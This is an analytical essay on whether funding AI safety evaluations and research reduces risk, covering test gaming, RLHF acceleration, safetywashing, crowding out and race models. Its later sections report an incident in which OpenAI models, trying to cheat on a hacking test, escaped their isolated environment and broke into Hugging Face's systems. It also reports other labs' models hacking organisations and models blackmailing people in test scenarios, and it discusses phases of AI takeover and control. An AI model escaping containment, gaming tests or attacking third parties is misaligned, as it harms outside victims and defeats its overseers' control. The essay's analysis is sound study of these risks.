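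The outside reviewers were less sure that the July models fell short of Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, they agreed that the risk from these models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-driven progress.

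The company probably would not have admitted this so readily if the admission had required it to stop. But the admission is worth less because it carries no such requirement. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold requires an outside review only if the company also judges that it has significantly redacted the public report, and it leads to a delay only under certain conditions that depend on rivals.

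### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can itself make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

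These clauses don't cover the case the company gave as its reason for changing the policy, in which several developers are close together and some are careless. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it didn't specify when it would do so.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done so and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

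OpenAI therefore starts with strict safeguards and may loosen them when a rival is careless, as Anthropic could under its old exception. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them when its rivals are careful or far behind. Under both policies, what happens after a failed test depends on how other companies behave. A rival's careless release can lower OpenAI's standard, though not all the way to the rival's level. Anyone who funds evaluations of one developer should therefore also ask how likely its rivals are to release something similar without safeguards, because that affects whether a failed test will stop anything.

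### What did the change cost?

Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, and perhaps regulators. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

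Others are less forgiving. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's complaints included the dropped commitment and a separate, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote to meet its legal obligations, which sets no binding rules for models the company uses internally. Amodei defended both as necessary flexibility. He argued that Anthropic has made many costly choices for safety, and that it can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier.

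The direct loss depends on how often a flag would have stopped a release under the old policy, and nobody observed that. If the company would have used its exception anyway, little has changed. Anthropic decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview after the change, which shows that an assessment can still stop a release without a binding rule. But that decision was voluntary, and an evaluator can't count on the company to repeat it when a rival is closer behind.

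### What evaluations have achieved

The calculation so far counts only decisions about the model under test, so it misses much of what evaluations have done. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, because it needed them before it could release more capable models. In the earlier example, the developer removes such dangers before the test, so they produce no flags.

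OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Lawmakers then based California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act partly on these frameworks. A company can't repeal these laws the way it can drop a voluntary promise. But companies still write much of the content of the frameworks that the laws require, which is why Calvin objected to Anthropic's weaker framework.

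Evaluations can also give companies, governments and the public a shared picture of the danger. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, but it concedes that this mostly didn't happen, because the results were too ambiguous. The newer Risk Reports may do better. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of them, but writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report disclosed a good deal that the company could have kept quiet, including a production training run in which it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

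A disclosure like that can lead another company to check its own training, even if it doesn't affect the release of the model concerned. An estimate of the value of evaluations should include such effects, but they are much harder to attribute to one test or one donor.

### What makes an evaluation hard to game?

The crash tests suggest that evaluators should test more than one version of each danger and change the test without warning, so that the easiest way to pass is to make the whole system safer. Keeping the questions secret helps for the same reason, although it gives honest developers less information about what to fix. The leaderboard suggests that evaluators should limit retries, or at least require developers to report every version they tested. An evaluator who can see how a company trained its model can also check whether the training resembled the test.

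It matters who does the testing. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead, to have reasons to be candid, and to have no financial interest in the company. Those are good criteria, but a review is compulsory only in a narrow set of cases, and the company's leaders help decide whether a case qualifies. In the inspection game, checks work better when they happen at a fixed rate whatever the developer does. The audits under the White House accord could provide such checks if the auditors, rather than the companies, choose what to examine and when.

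An evaluator also needs some say over what happens after a failed test. The adapted test flags 40% of dangerous models and stops half of those, which reduces risk by 20%. To reduce risk by 30% instead, a funder could improve the test until it flags 60%, or make three-quarters of flags stop a release, for example through a law or a contract. The funder can compare what each would cost, but should expect the tougher rule to encourage more gaming. If gaming pushed the detection rate down from 40% to 27%, the extra benefit would be gone.

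## Does safety research speed up dangerous capabilities?

Many safety techniques make models more useful, so developers have no reason to resist them, though they do have reason to game tests that their models might fail. But such work also brings forward more capable AI, by an amount called acceleration. If the danger arrives sooner, there is less time to prepare for it.

Some safety methods directly improve products, such as training that makes a system do what its users want. Research on what happens inside a model can have the same double use. An engineer who can see why a model gives deceptive answers may also see why it fails at mathematics, and use that to train a better model.

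Safety research also advances capabilities through money and people, though more slowly. Safety work that keeps a chatbot from abusing customers helps it bring in revenue, which its maker can spend on larger models. Researchers who learn to train large models for safety research also gain skills that capability teams want.

### The dispute over human feedback

Most of the argument has been about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the first so that its answers score highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful without being harmful. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

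Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because a model trained to imitate good answers does nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF once it became valuable. He also expected safety researchers to add little to progress by accident, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days.

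The most detailed criticism came from a commenter on the post, who estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. The commenter argued that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their makers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF let developers prevent this. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

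Their estimates were closer than their rhetoric suggested. The commenter put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, objects to the reasoning more than the numbers. It argues that useful ideas can go unnoticed for years. For example, a few enthusiasts knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, long before AI companies trained their models to do it. It also argues that if every safety researcher assumes somebody else would soon have made the same discovery, their small accelerations add up, and that because AI progress is roughly exponential, a small gain now has large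 effects later.

The point about exponential growth is weaker than it looks, because an early gain has a growing effect only if it also speeds up later progress, for instance by attracting investment, as the commenter thought ChatGPT had done. Suppose capability doubles every six months and a safety method raises it by 1%. The method's absolute effect on capability grows over time, but capability still reaches any given level only 2.6 days sooner, whether the method arrives early or late. If progress depends on hardware that improves on its own schedule, an early lead shrinks. In Gan's model, research capacity doubles every year, so a one-off lead of a month would be worth only half a month a year later.

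### What happened afterwards

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and the commenter raised the estimate from $10 billion to $15 billion. But that growth doesn't show how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

A better test would compare similar models trained with and without RLHF. Christiano pointed to two versions of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used RLHF only for the second, and he had seen only modest differences between them. However, OpenAI had trained the first on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so both relied on human feedback. The comparison therefore shows that reinforcement learning added little to the feedback, but not what would have happened without the feedback. The two versions may also have differed in their underlying data.

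In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for its aggressive replies. The commenter called the chatbot economically unviable and believed, based on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Microsoft may have just done the training badly.

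Later events support the critics' broader point that a company may need a model to behave well before it can sell it. For example, Anthropic's classifiers allowed it to release a model of a class it had been withholding. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay that favours safety methods with commercial benefits, uses RLHF as an early example of a safety method that improves capabilities. So the two camps no longer disagree much about the direction of the effect.

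The size of the speedup is still unsettled, because nobody knows how much later someone else would have done the work. Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, its safety benefits were inevitable too, and Christiano could claim no credit for them. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is right, but an estimate then has to count both the benefits and the acceleration from having RLHF sooner. He also thought a better argument against people like him was that safety-minded researchers had helped to train language models at all.

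### Safetywashing

Researchers can more easily tell whether a project has accelerated capabilities if they can measure safety separately. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues suspected that many safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

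They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, and found the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and it became each model's capability score. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. All the benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer:

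| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Progress in supervising superhuman AI (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Fair decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
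| Not flattering users (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. On some of the others, more capable models did worse.

These correlations show that capable models score well on many safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. But a funder should give a project little credit for raising a score that would have risen anyway as models grew. Researchers are also tempted to raise such a score by doing capability work and calling it safety research. Ren and colleagues think this has happened in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. They write that people increasingly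 use the term for methods that improve performance in mathematics.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 53 models, 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark is widely used to measure bias but seems to measure reasoning instead, and it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

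Some of this overlap may come from how researchers build the tests. Desai and colleagues found that, in a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the choice of metric and models matters too. They studied R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a 71% correlation with their scores on a general knowledge test, but their success at recognising the safe records alone had a correlation of only 16%. The second correlation was 85% for the first nine models they tested, so a smaller study would have reached the opposite conclusion.

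Capability also has different effects on different dangers. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate computers and found that those better at following instructions generally behaved more safely, though capability alone didn't make them safe. Wang and colleagues gave 21 models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, and the models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse.

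There is also no single score for the kind of safety that doesn't improve with capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine benchmarks that seemed hard to use for safetywashing, based on Ren's data. Apart from the three that test jailbreaks, many of them barely correlated with each other. A funder therefore has to ask which danger each project reduces, and whether the next generation of models would have reduced that danger anyway.

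### How much risk does lost time add?

Acceleration comes in days or weeks and safety benefits in basis points, so comparing them requires an exchange rate. Gan's model of three racing labs supplies one. At racing speed in its 75% scenario, the cumulative hazard H rises by 0.083 if every lab finishes a month sooner. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so for small changes

added probability of catastrophe = added H × probability of survival

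The probability of survival comes in because extra hazard can only do harm in cases where the catastrophe would not have happened anyway. In Gan's 25% scenario, a lost month adds only 0.017 to H. The rest is arithmetic, with 730 hours in a month:

| Step | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Added H per month lost | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Probability of survival | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Added probability of catastrophe per month | 2.1 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |
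| The same in basis points | 208 | 128 |
| Hours of acceleration that add one basis point | 3.5 | 5.7 |

A safety project that lowers the risk by one basis point doesn't reduce the risk overall if it also speeds up all the labs by 3.5 hours in the 75% scenario, or 5.7 hours in the 25% scenario. Suppose a project would lower the risk by 10 basis points but speeds up all the labs by a day. That day adds 6.8 basis points in the 75% scenario and 4.2 in the 25% scenario, so the offset shares are 0.68 and 0.42. If only one of the three labs speeds up and its rivals don't react, the added risk is a third as large.

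These numbers come from assumed scenarios, and whether they are positive or negative depends on how people use the extra time. In Gan's model, the safety knowledge gained in an extra month lowers H by about 0.108 in the 75% scenario, while the longer exposure to existing systems raises it by about 0.026. If people learned nothing about safety in that month, only the second effect would remain, and acceleration would reduce the risk. With the risk at full speed held at 75%, the two effects balance when a month of safety research produces about a quarter of the knowledge Gan assumes.

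The exchange rate also applies only to time lost during the takeoff period, when AI is already automating its own development. If we apply it to RLHF anyway, three days of acceleration would add about 20 basis points of risk in the 75% scenario. At Impact List's price, removing that much risk would cost $2.4 billion.

Whether 20 basis points is a fair estimate of the harm depends on which three days of safety work are lost. Christiano notes that very little work to reduce AI risk was going on in a typical week of 2018. If safety work grows in response to AI progress, then speeding up that progress by three days loses three days of this sparse early work, and the harm is much less than 20 basis points. If safety work instead grows on its own schedule, as institutions and laws slowly develop, the lost days come from the end, when far more people would have been working on the problem. Conjecture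 takes the second view and treats the arrival of lethal AI as a hard deadline. Both views are probably partly right, since ChatGPT attracted many people to AI safety but didn't make legislatures work faster.

### The case for useful safety methods

Some acceleration may be justified. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because only those systems show the failures that matter. He also argues that holding back useful techniques creates an overhang, in which people underestimate what AI can do and then catch up abruptly. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF. Conjecture replies that removing an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody knows in advance which ones are safe to discover.

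More capable models can also do some of the safety research themselves. Gan's calibration leaves this out, since a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge however capable the models are. If better models made that research more productive, an early month with weak models would be worth less than a later month with strong ones. It would then make sense to reach useful models quickly and stay at that level for a long time. But a technique that speeds up progress to that level will usually speed up progress beyond it as well. A commenter on Christiano's post also pointed out that AI research assistants would help reckless developers too.

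The other argument is about adoption. Many developers will avoid safety measures that require extra resources or reduce performance, a burden people in the field call an alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a hypothetical technique that makes AI both safe and so much more capable that anyone who wants to compete has to use it.

The exchange rate can show when that would be worthwhile. Suppose a safety method would lower the risk by 40 basis points if every developer used it, but it makes products worse, so only developers responsible for a quarter of the risk adopt it. The risk then falls by 10 basis points. A second method would reduce risk just as much if everyone used it, and everyone does because it improves products, but it also speeds up the field by two days. In the 75% scenario, those two days add about 14 basis points of risk, leaving a net reduction of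 26. The second method remains the better choice unless it speeds up the field by more than 4.4 days, or 7.2 days in the 25% scenario.

This trade-off assumes that the danger comes from a system that escapes its developers' control. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the more fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. If so, a method that makes AI obey its users removes less of the risk than the example assumes, while the acceleration does just as much harm. He concludes that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

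The popular method's advantage also depends on developers being free to refuse the costly one. If a law required all developers to use the costly method, that method would achieve the full 40 basis points without any acceleration.

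## Does outside safety work replace what others would have done?

Developers gladly adopt safety methods that improve their products, so they might have paid for such a method without a donor's help. If so, the donation mostly saves them money. Donated work can also displace safety effort indirectly, by preventing the small failures that would have led companies and governments to do more. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes both mechanisms and argues that they became far more important in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

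### The safety that companies buy for themselves

Some safety work pays for itself, because it protects a company's brand and makes lawsuits and regulation less likely. In the essay's model, companies fund this work only until more of it stops being profitable, so donated work of the same kind replaces work they would have done themselves.

Suppose a foundation donates $10 million of safety work, $6 million of which the developer would otherwise have paid for. The developer then cancels its own $6 million, so total safety work rises by only $4 million. If every dollar of the work is equally useful, the offset share is 0.6, and Impact List's price of $120 million per basis point becomes $300 million.

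The developer can also spend the freed $6 million on something else. According to the essay, companies will probably use most of such savings to race faster, but the harm is minor because their safety budgets are so small. That harm can still offset much of the benefit, because small sums also do little good. At Impact List's price, the $10 million would lower the risk by 0.083 basis points if nobody responded, and crowding out cuts that reduction to 0.033. Suppose the industry spends $600 billion a year and progress is proportional to spending. The freed $6 million then buys about five minutes of progress, which raises the risk by 0.025 basis points at the exchange rate from Gan's 75% scenario. The net reduction is 0.008 basis points, so the offset share is 0.9.

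This probably overstates the harm. Extra money usually buys less than proportional progress, and Gan's exchange rate applies only to the takeoff period. Someone who trusts a company to spend the money well might count the saving as a benefit. But published research can save money at every company that would have paid for similar work.

The $6 million figure is invented, and the essay doesn't estimate the real one, which will vary with the kind of work. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for protection against dangers that don't threaten their sales or reputation, so donations for that work displace less company spending. Timing also matters, because if a developer would have built the same tool two months later, the donation buys two months of protection.

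Donated work can also increase what companies spend on safety. If a new method makes each dollar of a company's own safety spending more effective, safety becomes a better investment than capabilities, and the company spends more on it. The offset share is then negative. Donors should therefore prefer research that companies have to build on over finished products that companies can use instead of doing their own safety work.

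### Preventing the failures that people learn from

The essay's second mechanism works like a thermostat. A warning sign (a visible, survivable failure) worries companies, governments and the public, who put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, the worry fades, and so does the effort. If a donor prevents failures, others do less safety work and failures stay as common as before, just as adding an electric heater to a room with a thermostat makes the boiler run less but leaves the temperature unchanged.

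People settle on the amount of safety that seems adequate given the failures they see. That amount may be far too little, for instance if AI systems are hiding their bad behaviour. Responses are also irregular, because serious problems can stay hidden and then appear suddenly, and governments may do too little or too much about them.

If a failure would have prompted as much safety work as the donor paid for, preventing it achieves nothing in the long run. If it would have prompted something bigger, such as a treaty, preventing it does harm. Suppose a small failure has a 50% chance of happening this year. Donated work cuts that to 30% and also directly lowers the risk of catastrophe by one basis point. If the failure did happen, governments might adopt protections that lower the risk by 50 basis points. The result depends on how likely they are to do so:

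| Chance that a failure leads to the protections | Risk reduction lost by preventing failures | Net change in risk | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 basis points | falls by 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1 basis point | none | 1 |
| 30% | 3 basis points | rises by 2 | 3 |

Unlike the offset share from crowding out, this one can exceed 1, because governments can do far more than any donor.

The essay argues that the harm will probably be slight, because a donor who withholds funding may not get a large warning sign anyway. Smaller failures may come first and lead companies to fix the problem before a large one happens. The mechanism also doesn't count against work that leaves the number of visible failures unchanged, such as research on aligning far more capable systems or on verifying a treaty.

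### When a failure can no longer be contained

The argument for letting failures happen works only while people can survive them. The essay divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI systems couldn't take over the world even without control measures such as monitoring and isolation. In the second, they could take over only if those measures were missing. In the third, they could take over despite the measures, so survival depends on whether the systems themselves are safe.

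Good controls in the first phase can hide a problem that the public would have learned from, but a missing control in the second phase could be fatal. The essay therefore suggests that companies shouldn't implement control techniques yet, and it favours research on them that is kept secret until later. It doesn't settle how long the techniques take to implement or when companies should start, though it says that could be soon.

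Very little doubt about the phase is enough to reverse this advice. In the example, each failure has a 10% chance of prompting protections worth 50 basis points, so it lowers the risk by 5 basis points on average. If more than one such failure in 2,000 escaped containment and caused a catastrophe, preventing them all would be safer. Anyone who recommends leaving controls off needs to be extremely confident that the first phase isn't over.

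### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) writes that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

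OpenAI describes its first changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models on research clusters for any work where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. It began requiring monitoring whenever models above a certain capability used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

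*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two-week pause was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. On 26 September, OpenAI announced another pause, this one in training its most advanced models, and two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists other companies' disclosures of their own failures. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

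Governments also moved quickly, mostly with investigations and proposals. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the American government shut down or restrict risky models. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California issued one on 30 September. The Senate held a hearing the same day. Six companies that signed the White House accord in September have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, though Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary.

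### How much of this did the incident cause?

According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined their urgency. Eight days later, however, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it described them as a response to both the incident and the abilities of its upcoming Astra model.

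Astra's hacking ability, rather than the incident, could plausibly explain why OpenAI slowed down. On 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, which already committed the company to pausing development at that level. The incident probably caused the first restrictions, because OpenAI imposed them before that date. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the later, larger slowdown.

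There are also reasons to think the incident changed a lot. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had recently warned that many of them were quietly walking back their commitments. The trend before the incident was therefore toward less caution, whereas companies acted more cautiously after it. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed their own cases within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

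Less visible failures had produced much smaller responses. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while" and that the company always tried to patch them. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw models communicating and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. The broad response came only after the models had broken into another company's systems and the public knew about it. This supports the essay's claim that visible failures drive safety effort, but it also shows a company can receive a warning and do little about it.

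The incident probably caused less of the legislation. The shutdown bill cites it directly, but the Frontier Act, which would require AI developers to report critical safety incidents, was evidently already in preparation. Hashim, in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, notes that the act's sponsors introduced it that week with a new name and new provisions. The White House had finalised its voluntary tests of models' hacking ability by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so officials had probably begun work on them before the disclosure.

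OpenAI found in its own investigation that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Suppose a donor had paid for this monitoring in the spring and the team had stopped the models in time. Hugging Face would have escaped the attack, and OpenAI would probably still have slowed down in August because of Astra. But Anthropic and Meta would have had less reason to search their records, and the attorneys general would have had no breach to investigate. When estimating the monitoring's value, the donor should subtract only the value of these weakened or lost responses, because Astra would probably have led OpenAI to slow down anyway.

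The incident also changed how much of OpenAI's own work such a gift would replace. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning didn't cover the tests involved, so donated monitoring would have replaced little of the company's own. By late August OpenAI was paying for that monitoring itself, and a similar gift would mostly have saved the company money. An estimate of the share replaced can therefore go out of date within weeks. In the essay's view, crowding out explains few of the past mistakes in safety funding, because companies had so little commercial reason to do the relevant work.

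### Reasons to prevent failures anyway

Hugging Face suffered a real loss and did not choose to bear it for the sake of a better political response. Preventing a failure reliably avoids that kind of harm, while the benefit of a warning depends on what politicians do with it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand the lead to China. Dempsey thinks that some of the new measures could be effective but that a lot of the activity may be "churn". In the example, preventing failures is clearly worthwhile if the chance of a useful response is 2% rather than 10%.

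A warning can also mobilise opponents of regulation. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, many technology companies signed an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The following Monday, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, interprets both moves as an effort to prevent a crackdown. The companies had a reasonable argument, since Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to detect the intrusion after a closed one refused to help. But people who worry about open models drew the opposite lesson, so a donor can't assume that a failure will lead to the protections they want.

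Waiting is also risky because some safety work takes time. Four weeks after its disclosure, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold because it hadn't finished moving them to more secure systems. It had a strong motive and plenty of engineers, and the failure it was responding to was over. A company that started only after a worse failure might not get those weeks. Research done before the warning can make the company's response faster and better. In that case the research and the response are complements, and the research does more than prevent failures.

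The same is true of policy work. The essay suggests that countries might have been better prepared for later pandemics if, before Covid-19, well-funded groups had been lobbying for preparedness and had plans ready for governments to adopt. It therefore recommends funding advocacy about AI risk.

Better reporting rules would let people learn from failures without having more of them. Booth explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act didn't oblige OpenAI to disclose the attack because they cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The European Union's AI Act did make the attack reportable, although Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may not be. If companies had to report the failures they catch internally, a donor could pay for monitoring that stops an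 attack and the public would still hear about it. This would greatly reduce the conflict between prevention and warning, though people may give less attention to a near miss than to an attack with a real victim.

Companies can respond to this kind of work too, by lobbying against it. According to the essay, they will probably spend more when advocates do, but even cancelling the advocates' gains would probably cost them much more than the advocates spent. The history of the RAISE Act suggests that companies are willing to pay. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, says the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and that the requirement disappeared after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

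## Does publicity about the danger slow the race or speed it up?

Companies can respond to public warnings by lobbying, but also by building faster. A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that AI will be extremely powerful, so it gives a developer reasons both to slow down and to speed up.

Suppose a company could speed up its research, which would raise its chance of winning the race by 10 percentage points and the probability of a catastrophe by 2. The company values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −400. Speeding up has an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss of 8, so the company does it. If a warning convinces the company that the added risk is 3 points, the expected loss rises to 12 and the company holds back. But if the same warning also convinces it that winning is worth 150, the expected gain rises to 15 and it speeds up. A warning slows this company only if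 it raises the ratio of the company's estimate of the danger to its estimate of the prize by more than 25%.

In Gan's model of three racing labs, a larger prize for commercial leadership leads the labs to put more of their computing power into capability research and makes catastrophe more likely. When leadership makes up a quarter of the industry's total value, the labs put 8% of their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. These figures rise to 50% and 75% when leadership makes up half of the value, and to 95% and 81% when it makes up three-quarters.

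The effect of a warning depends on who hears it. Voters can't win the race, so news that AI is powerful mostly strengthens their case for controlling it. Companies, investors and governments may take the same news as a reason to build it first.

### What rivals learn about each other

Publicity can also reveal how far along each competitor is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied this by adding luck to Armstrong's race. Two states have random capabilities x between 0 and µ, choose precautions s and score x − s, as before, but the higher score doesn't always win. The first state's chance of winning is

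e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) ÷ (e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) + e^(m(x₂ − s₂)))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the winner is random. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%. The winner still causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

If both states know both capabilities and the leader always wins, the leader chooses precautions equal to the gap in capability divided by the enmity between the states. Any more caution would let its rival overtake it. With enmity at 0.9, the results are:

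| Gap in capability | Leader's precautions | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

States that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically, and states that discover they are far apart can afford to be careful. Whether openness is good overall depends on how often each discovery happens. Averaging over all possible capabilities, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

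| Range of capabilities (µ) | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Learning about the rival makes little difference to the risk when µ is 1, but doubles it when µ is 3. A highly capable state that knows only its own position expects to win and stays careful, so the danger comes mainly from the rare races in which both states are weak. Once each state also knows the other's position, two strong states that are close in capability will cut corners on safety too.

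Public knowledge of the labs' relative positions can make the race safer if luck plays a large enough part in who wins, because close rivals gain less by cutting corners when the leader often loses anyway. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m, which measures how reliably the leader wins, is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6. Nobody has measured m for AI, so we can't use the model to predict whether publishing the labs' positions would help.

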